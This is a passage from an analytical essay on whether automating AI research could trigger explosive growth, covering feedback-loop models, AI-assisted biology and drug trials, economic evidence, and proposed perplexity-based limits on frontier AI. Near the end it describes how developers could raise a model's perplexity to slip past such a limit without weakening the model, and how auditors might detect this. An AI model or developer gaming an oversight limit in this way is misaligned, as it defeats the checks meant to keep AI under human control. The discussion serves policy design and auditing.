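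That is a good reply, but the historical record is hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, so growth in compute may have hidden a slowdown in discovery. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the company gets more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for different methods.

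A reader's comment below Davidson's post shows that the result also depends heavily on the starting point. In a world with today's computers but only one slow researcher, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligences could work only about four times as fast as that researcher. This is absurd, since today's companies already work much faster than that.

Davidson concluded that compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after efficiency had risen by a few orders of magnitude. He estimated a 10–40% chance of a large explosion, in which training efficiency would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

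### How long each round takes

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but a company has to build and test a better AI system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it can't fall below a month, there can be at most twelve generations a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but a singularity would be impossible no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

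Forethought accepts that training a new generation of models could take months, but expects better algorithms to also shorten training runs. A company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner instead of making the model more capable. Capabilities would then improve more slowly, but their growth could still accelerate.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a limit on how fast an improvement's effect on later progress can grow. The limit depends on the ratio of the strength of feedback to the rate at which research gets harder, which is similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If this ratio is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by at most half per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year. In his basic model, more compute or more researchers would speed up progress without changing the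 ratio. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI development has become self-sustaining, and a self-sustaining process could at first look like an ordinary speed-up.

Burtsev also finds that AI development as a whole could be self-sustaining even if no single company's research is. An advance at one laboratory improves the tools at another, whose discoveries later help the first. Estimates based on one company can leave out this feedback between laboratories.

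### The core loop in September 2026

The equation for r starts from full automation, but AI now does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask what happens when today's systems get slightly better. In what they call the core loop, greater efficiency raises AI's capabilities, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency. Progress would accelerate without extra people or compute if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

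(returns to research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort) > 1

The first number is r, which they set at 1 because efficiency and research inputs each seem to have tripled every year. The second is the gain in capability per unit increase in the natural log of efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's AECI is based. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so the second number is about 6.5 (4.5 / ln 2). The third is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. Its threshold is about 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

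The best available evidence suggests a gain of about 9% per index point. In a survey for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped at all, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The core loop is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or a little under 0.6. A doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, too little to produce the next doubling at the same speed.

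This figure is very rough and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research effort also includes compute, so it rises by less than staff productivity. But 9% is an average, and recent improvements probably helped more than earlier ones. If half of the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Using Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for r, instead of 1, would also bring the loop to about 1.1. So the calculation is weak evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026, and it doesn't show how far the loop was from that point.

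A month later, METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably. This is consistent with a loop of 0.6, which still makes progress faster than it would be without AI. The acceleration, however, depends on continued growth in compute and staff.

Some direct evidence of diminishing returns also comes from a METR test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which people and AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run gained little more. They may have been able to find only the easy improvements.

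Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%. A second tenfold improvement saves only another 4.5% of the original total, because nearly all the remaining compute goes into the other step. AI research might therefore accelerate sharply for a while, then stall until AI learns to do the part that limits further progress.

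### The loop from output to data

Cunningham and colleagues also model a loop in which the output that AI adds pays for more data and training compute, much as in the data and feedback account. A strong enough loop would accelerate growth even if AI never discovered a new algorithm.

The equation works for one company as well as for the whole economy, with revenue in place of GDP. This loop already operates at AI developers, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year and who have used some of it to buy chips and data. But investors provide most of their money, so their spending depends partly on what people expect AI to do later.

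The strengths of the loops add up. A core loop of 0.6 and an output loop of 0.5 (an invented figure) are each too weak to sustain themselves, but together they make 1.1, which is enough. So even if each account is wrong that its own loop is sufficient, the two combined could still cause a growth explosion. There is also a third loop, in which extra output pays for compute used in research.

The whole-economy feedback loop seems weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Those effects are much too small to finance a growth explosion, although executives may be poor judges of what future models will do.

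The output loop is also likely to be slower than the core loop. A company can copy an improved training program in seconds, while building data centres or recording how people do a job takes much longer. It can still strengthen over many years, as the older loop between people and ideas did.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop needs only narrow capabilities, while GDP depends on broad ones. The effect on growth therefore depends on what share of each efficiency gain carries over to broad skills, and on whether that share falls over time. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes further progress in algorithms 15% faster, but improves broad skills by a quarter less than the doubling before it, because models have already learned most of what the existing data on ordinary jobs can teach them. After each doubling, broad skills then improve at 1.15 × 0.75, or about 0.86 times their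 previous rate. Progress in broad skills slows even as AI research speeds up, and GDP does not explode. If the benefit fell by only a tenth at each doubling, broad skills would accelerate too, though only slightly.

Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. They expect it to include software, games and much of mathematics, which have some economic value of their own.

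The two kinds of skill might not stay separate. A system optimized only to raise its benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, and the shortage of data would then matter much less. Forethought and Patel expect roughly this. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible, but think AI might be good at measurable improvements and poor at the major breakthroughs this would require.

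They cite a different argument, from work by Ho and others in 2024, that data will not be a bottleneck. On this view, most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which has a similar effect to enlarging the dataset. But that evidence mostly concerns pretraining, and a method that learns twice as much from each web page still can't learn a procedure that nobody has written down.

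### Feedback between sectors

Each model so far has treated either AI research on its own or the economy as a single block. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as an "innovation network" of sectors that each do research and benefit from one another's discoveries. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software.

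Growth becomes explosive in the model if two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The technological feedback is that discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and the economic feedback is that higher output pays for more research.

An example with invented numbers shows how sectors can reinforce each other. Suppose that each time software efficiency doubles, software improves 2^0.6 times as fast, or about 1.52 times. On its own, software's percentage growth rate would fall, because the speed of improvement has to double to keep that rate constant. Suppose the same is true of chips. Now suppose that a doubling in either sector also multiplies the speed of improvement in the other by 2^0.5. When both sectors double, each improves 2^1.1 times as fast, or about 2.14 times, so the percentage growth rate rises in both.

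In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI fully automates software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. Their model reached a singularity within six years. This suggests that growth could explode before AI can do most of the jobs in the economy.

However, the simulation starts from full automation of software research, while evidence from inside the laboratories shows that people still make many of the important decisions. The result still holds despite bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough. Supporters of the data and feedback account doubt that they will be, because they expect each new job to need its own records and practice tasks. Research outside software may also have to wait for slow physical experiments.

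Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that single loops could sustain acceleration by themselves:

- about 50% for the software loop
- about 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips
- about 80% for the loop in which AI helps to produce more chips

The loop most likely to cause a growth explosion probably also needs the most physical construction, which would make an eventual acceleration more likely than a sudden one. Both claims are judgements, and the first depends heavily on the disputed value of r.

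### Efficiency and capability

All the estimates of r treat research effort as a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models efficiency and capability separately, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires both to improve quickly enough.

If only efficiency improves, the work that AI can't do limits progress. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more tasks.

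The efficiency condition is again that r exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by a factor of about 2.4, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. He mainly measures the compute needed to run a model, because this determines how many AI researchers a company can have. His most relevant evidence is the falling price of getting a fixed score on a graduate-level science test.

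Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it previously couldn't. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. After accounting for how much the tasks depend on one another, he estimates that the return for capability, which also needs to exceed 1, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

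Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Efficiency met its condition in 56% of the draws, capability met its own in 85%, and both did in 49%. The 49% mostly reflects how uncertain the inputs are, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

For anyone who already accepted an r of about 1, the second condition lowers the chance of an explosion only a little. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

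Tadepalli leaves out the compute that companies use for experiments and training, so his result can't be used to answer the compute objection. METR's tasks come from software and research, so the high return for capability is for narrow skills and may be much lower for work that a program can't easily check.

### The missing numbers

Some values in these models would favour one account over the other:

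| Quantity | Value that favours automated search | Value that favours data and feedback | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | Above 1 without new data from people | Above 1 only with such data | About 0.8 to 4, with methods and data combined |
| Ease of replacing experiments with researchers | High | Low | Two contradictory estimates |
| Gain in research effort per point of AI capability | Above about 15% | Below it | Perhaps 9%, and probably rising |
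| Gain in capability from more data | Small | Large | No estimate for the leading models |
| Gain in output from capability | Matters little at first | Large | Little direct evidence |
| Benefit of better algorithms to broad skills | Steady or rising | Falling unless data grows too | No direct estimate |

The most important gap is in the fourth row. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of how much AI developers spend on data. They want companies to publish the figure, and suggest that outsiders could estimate part of it from data suppliers' accounts. Mercor's revenue is one such figure, but it covers only one supplier and excludes the data that laboratories make themselves.

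A company's spending is evidence of how much it believes each input contributes. To get the best result for its money, it should keep buying an input until another dollar spent on it gains no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. Under standard assumptions, a 1% increase in an input then raises the result by about 1% times that input's share of the budget. If data took 10% of the budget, a 1% increase in data would raise the result by about 0.1%. Greenblatt's guess that companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data would imply a smaller effect.

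But this method can't show what would happen if the supply of data stopped growing. Patel's point about oil applies here, since an input can be cheap and still be essential. To find out, researchers would need to track how spending on data changes as compute grows. If companies have to spend a rising share of their budgets on data to keep improving their models, data is becoming the bottleneck. If the share falls while models keep improving at the same pace, automated methods are probably replacing data.

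The compute objection might be easier to settle. Companies could randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and staff and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, compute is not much of a bottleneck yet.

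## Drug trials, gene databases and the slow experiments of the wider economy

AI research on software can set off growth in other fields only if research there speeds up too, and much of that research has to wait for results from cells, animals and patients. Two announcements from September 2026 show how much the wait matters. In one, AI agents searched a gene database in less than a day and found a system whose function nobody knew. In the other, a drug that AI had helped design years earlier entered the last stage of human trials, with approval still three to four years away.

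### The 21-hour search

Anthropic's biologists gave about 950 Claude agents one broad instruction, to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that laboratories use as tools. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents added new tasks as they went.

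Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search took 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the human scientists. At $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize's founders used in their estimates, the search would have cost about $3,200.

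The most interesting report came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats provides guides that direct an enzyme to its target.

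Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why ordinary software might have missed this. A standard search program sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it overlooks oddities they didn't anticipate. Human experts can spot such oddities but can't read billions of sequences, whereas the agents could do both.

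Later laboratory work has answered only the first question about the system. Anthropic's scientists found that the virus copies the repeats into distinct short RNAs, which in one virus made up as much as 8% of all its RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably do something. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or works on these RNAs, and in early October its function was still unknown. Finding out will take experiments on what the RNAs attach to and what the partner protein does.

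### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already described the same system in unpublished work. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and said he could not prove any. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

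Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to a New York Times story that the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders can't settle the matter while the Copenhagen work is unpublished.

The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves for originality more than how much it deserves for speed. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that other researchers say they have studied these structures since 2022. If they are right, the agents took a day to find something specialists already knew about, and neither group has yet published what the structures do. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin interpreted the result more modestly, saying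 that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Anthropic's paper has six authors, four of whom are senior molecular biologists.

The search also depended on data that other people had spent decades collecting. Yoon and colleagues note that sequence databases double every four years because laboratories keep sequencing DNA from the environment. AI made better use of this data without adding to it, so similar searches could produce many findings at first and then slow to the pace at which laboratories sequence new DNA.

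### Rentosertib, stage by stage

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose a protein to block and another to propose molecules that would block it. The approximate timeline is as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Length | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and designing the molecule | 2019 to 2020 | 18 months | Yes |
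| Safety tests in cells and animals | 2021 | about a year | Not noticeably |
| Phase 1: safety in healthy volunteers | 2022 to early 2023 | about a year | No |
| Phase 2a: 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks | mid-2023 to late 2024 | about 18 months | No |
| Preparing for Phase 3 | late 2024 to September 2026 | nearly 2 years | No |
| Phase 3 and approval | from September 2026 | 3 to 4 years expected | Not yet known |

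Insilico estimates that drug developers usually need two and a half to four years for the first stage, so AI saved one to two and a half years. If the drug wins approval on schedule, the whole process will have taken about ten and a half years, including a pause before Phase 3 that lasted longer than the design work. Without AI, it would have taken eleven and a half to thirteen years, so AI made the process 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

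Insilico Medicine (2026) calls its new trial of Rentosertib the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The trial will enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese hospitals, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026) ("Insilico's Rentosertib: first patient enrolled and dosed in Phase 3 trial"). Each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and the main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines over that year.

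Greater intelligence can't shorten the year it takes to observe a year's decline, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. Researchers also can't skip the trial, because many drugs that look good after Phase 2a later fail. In this drug's Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity while those on placebo lost 20, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the treatment lasted only 12 weeks.

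Still, one year of treatment explains only part of the three to four years. Each hospital has to find an average of seven suitable patients, the last patient starts long after the first, and regulators then review the results. Better organisation could shorten these steps. Anthropic says in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operations than on scientific ability.

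### What instant design would be worth

As in AI research, the steps that AI can't speed up set the limit. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and design takes 20% of that time. If AI makes design instant, eight years remain, and development is 10 / 8 = 1.25 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the process becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast. Even with an infinite s, the result can't exceed 1 / (1 − p). Halving the other eight years as well would leave four, a speed-up of 2.5 times.

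This calculation measures how long one drug takes, but growth depends more on how many good drugs arrive each year. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI could choose candidates well enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, though none would arrive sooner. That would be a bigger gain than designing drugs instantly. Companies could also run more trials at once if they could find the patients, doctors and money.

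A slow process can therefore be productive, but it is a poor basis for a feedback loop. If each round of learning takes ten years, researchers can build on the results of the last round only once a decade, however many drugs are in trials. Ord makes the same point about generation times measured in months.

### Faster laboratories

The outlook for faster feedback is better before a drug reaches patients, when laboratory tests are the main delay. In work Anthropic described in August 2026, two Claude models designed small proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many medicines do. The job usually takes specialists weeks or months per target, and Claude took 24 to 48 hours. Two outside companies then made and tested 1,320 designs. They found that 354 attached to their targets, and that 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked.

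Testing designs like these still takes weeks. As an invented example, suppose design and testing take four weeks each, so one round lasts 56 days. Cutting design to two days shortens the round to 30 days, which is 1.9 times as fast. Cutting testing to one week as well shortens it to nine days, which is 6.2 times as fast. With one-week tests but four weeks of design, the round would still take 35 days. The example shows why better AI and faster experiments would speed up research more together than separately, which fits the data and feedback account.

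Some laboratory delays are mostly time spent in a queue. In a second test, Claude Opus 5 analysed raw data from two instruments that chemists use to check what a compound is and how pure it is. It finished in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records show only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum for one of the instruments. Most of the four days was presumably waiting. Claude also said that four signals had disappeared when only two had, but caught the mistake when checking its work. The test covered one sample, which is far too few to estimate an error rate.

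Automated laboratories could cut the waiting further. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical reactions for robots to run, and had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by about 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials. The protein was also easier to measure than most results in biology, because it glows and a machine can detect how much of it a reaction has produced.

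In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to make 58 new materials in 17 days and reported making 41 of them. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that it had discovered no new materials. In many cases the software had apparently mistaken a known material for a new one with a more ordered arrangement of atoms. Because the automatic check was unreliable, working faster also meant producing wrong answers faster. Developers face the same problem with faulty graders in reinforcement learning.

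Errors can also arise before lab work begins. Anthropic warns that if an AI agent takes coordinates from the wrong version of a genome, everything that follows can be invalid. It proposes better biological databases, because even a stronger model can make mistakes when records are badly organised.

### Whether simulation can replace trials

If a computer could predict how a drug would affect a patient, researchers would not have to wait to see the effect. The protein experiment gives some idea of how far away that is. Claude used specialised programs to predict which designs would attach to their targets, and submitted only those that did well in these predictions. Depending on the set-up, 65% to 77% of the submitted designs still failed in the laboratory. For one target, a large bacterial protein with a smooth surface, none of 90 designs worked.

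These are good results for a field where 10–15% of designs usually succeed. But they show only whether one molecule sticks to another, which is one of the simplest questions about a drug. A trial tests whether blocking a protein for a year helps a sick person without causing harm elsewhere in the body.

AlphaZero could learn chess without human games because the rules are short and a computer can apply them perfectly. Nobody has a comparable set of rules for the human body. A model would have to learn them from data, and the most relevant data come from trials like rentosertib's, which will add data on 320 people in several years. The protein design programs that Claude used could learn from a public collection of protein structures that laboratories began building in 1971.

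Simulation will probably first replace some of the tests done before human trials. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some others, partly in favour of computer models. But if rentosertib's year of safety tests had been instant, the whole process would have been only about 1.1 times as fast. For human trials, the realistic near-term benefit is choosing better drug candidates, so that fewer trials are wasted.

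### Erdil and Barnett's case for ordinary work

If research outside software is this slow, AI might add more to growth by doing everything else. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued this in 2025 in the Epoch AI essay that attributed about 20% of US productivity growth to research. Their figures for 1988 to 2022 show where that share comes from:

| Source of growth in output per hour | Percentage points a year | Share |
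|---|---|---|
| More and better equipment per worker | about 0.95 | about 50% |
| Private research and development | 0.2 | about 10% |
| Public research and development | about 0.2 | about 10% |
| Everything else, such as better management and learning on the job | about 0.55 | about 30% |
| **Total** | **1.9** | **100%** |

They then compare the effects of increasing each input. The elasticity of output is the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. It is about 0.6 for labour, and they think it is roughly a fifth of that, or about 0.12, for research. Doubling the workforce would therefore raise output by 52% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.52), while doubling research would raise it by 9% (2^0.12 ≈ 1.09). Even if research caused all the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%.

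They also argue that research is one of the harder jobs to automate. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only six by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. So they expect AI to have taken over many ordinary jobs by the time it can do a medical scientist's whole job.

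Both September cases fit this. Agents did the database search, but people did all the laboratory work. Most of rentosertib's ten years goes to work involving patients, hospitals and regulators.

In *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil go further and say that medicine needs a bigger economy more than better research. Nobody could have mass-produced MRI scanners in 1925, whatever they spent on research, because the scanners need liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. Penicillin, discovered in 1928, did little for public health until wartime industry learned to make it in bulk. These examples show that research alone can be insufficient, but they don't show that it was the smaller part of the work. Somebody also had to invent the scanner and discover penicillin, and neither would have followed automatically from a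 larger economy.

### Replies to the argument

The growth figures probably understate research's contribution. They count new equipment separately, but companies would not keep buying machines for a century if research did not improve them. In the standard theory of long-run growth, each point of growth from new ideas raises output per worker by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 points, once the extra investment it leads to is included. Research's contribution then rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67, or from 20% of the total to 35%, which is still well under half.

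A second problem is that such figures may not hold for changes of many orders of magnitude, as Davidson said of manufacturing studies. This applies equally to automated workers and automated researchers, so it makes both elasticities less certain without favouring research.

Critics have also argued that AI research is unlike medical research. It needs no physical laboratory, few regulations apply to it, and its staff are expensive, so replacing them saves a lot of money. AI developers know the work well and have detailed records of it. Research can also tolerate failure, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be right nearly every time.

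Events since 2025 support this reply. Erdil and Barnett expected waves of ordinary automation to come before AI could fully take over research. AI has not fully taken over any research, but METR's evidence suggests that AI had made a large difference inside Anthropic by late 2026. Most executives elsewhere still reported no effect on their firms. The order Erdil and Barnett expected looks wrong for AI research, though it still looks right for medicine.

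Other critics accept the economics but doubt that GDP is the right measure. A cure for a common cancer would be worth much more to people than it would add to GDP, and automating chip design or weapons research could change the balance of power between countries while barely affecting growth. These are good reasons to care about automated research, but they don't make it a more likely cause of a growth explosion.

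### Data from AI at work

Automating ordinary work could also improve AI. Suppose a company uses AI to answer customers' requests, and its staff take over whenever the AI fails. Each request the staff resolve is an example of something the AI could not do, with a correct solution. The developer trains the next version on these examples, the AI handles more requests, and more companies buy it. This would supply the records of ordinary jobs that are missing, according to the data and feedback account, and nobody would have to pay experts to invent tasks.

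The loop can slow itself down, because a better AI makes fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 requests a day and fails on 200, and halving the failures takes 10,000 corrected examples. The developer will have these in 50 days. If the next halving takes 20,000 examples, it will take 200 days, because the AI now fails only 100 times a day. The developer would need four times as many customers to keep up the original pace, so the loop depends on AI spreading to new companies and new kinds of work. These numbers are invented, but any skill that gets harder to improve would show the same pattern.

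The best evidence for the loop comes from programming. Kourabi and Patel report that Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that sell AI coding tools, used data from their users to train their own competitive models, despite having far less money than the leading laboratories. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion, and tests soon show whether the code works, so the feedback is unusually clear. There is much less public evidence from other jobs. Laboratories still pay experts large sums to write tasks, including simulated office work, which suggests that the data they get from ordinary use is not yet enough.

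Access to data is another obstacle. Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, but Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed its use of this information for training. Amazon has blocked OpenAI's shopping agent from its site, and Kourabi and Patel expect other large platforms to restrict agents too. Mestre's complaint shows why customers may also object. A scientist who suspects that a developer learns from private drafts will stop sharing them. Developers that make promises like Anthropic's protect users by giving up some of the most valuable data.

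### The effect on output so far

The measured effects of AI on the economy are small, though studies of workers find slightly larger effects than the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked Americans how much time generative AI saved them. The savings averaged 1.4% of working hours across all workers, including those who did not use it, and the economists estimated that this could raise productivity by 1.1%.

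Saving workers time does not always increase output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared survey answers from 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. But as of 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard could detect no effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations they studied, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

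Both studies covered chatbots, before companies had agents that could finish a day's work alone, so the effect may well be larger now. But a gain of 1.1% over the two years after ChatGPT's release is about half a percentage point a year. A growth explosion would require the world economy to grow about 27 percentage points a year faster than it does now.

High scores on tests of professional work have not closed this gap. Kourabi and Patel describe GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judged the work of GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model, at least as good as a human professional's on 71% of them. The tasks are mostly digital and come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which real jobs often lack.

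GDP is also a late indicator. Companies often have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, and research takes even longer to affect GDP. If rentosertib works, patients outside trials will probably not benefit until 2029 or 2030, about a decade after an AI system proposed the molecule.

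## What each account implies for limits on AI progress

In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

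The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had proposed it eight days earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people get better at understanding and monitoring AI.

A perplexity limit would restrict pretraining whether the gains came from better methods, better data or more compute. It would not restrict reinforcement learning, which would produce much of the future progress according to the data and feedback account, and it would not stop automated researchers from looking for better methods. How much the limit would slow AI therefore depends on which account is right.

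### How perplexity works

Suppose a test text has four words, and a model gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/256. Perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n),

which here is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.8. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that researchers use to compare language models.

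Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

The earlier, flatter part of the curve shows the weakness of the measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. In those years nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pretraining. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little test data.

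### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

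| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If the two indexes have similar scales, that gain equals nearly five doublings of efficiency, or a factor of about 30, at Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 points per doubling.

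Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. In the four-word example, if a developer trains the model to give the first word a probability of 1/512 instead of 1/2, perplexity rises from 4 to 16, although the other three predictions are as good as before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme version, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

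Auditors would notice that trick. They might find it harder to judge a developer that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model to predict several tokens at once, since either change could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

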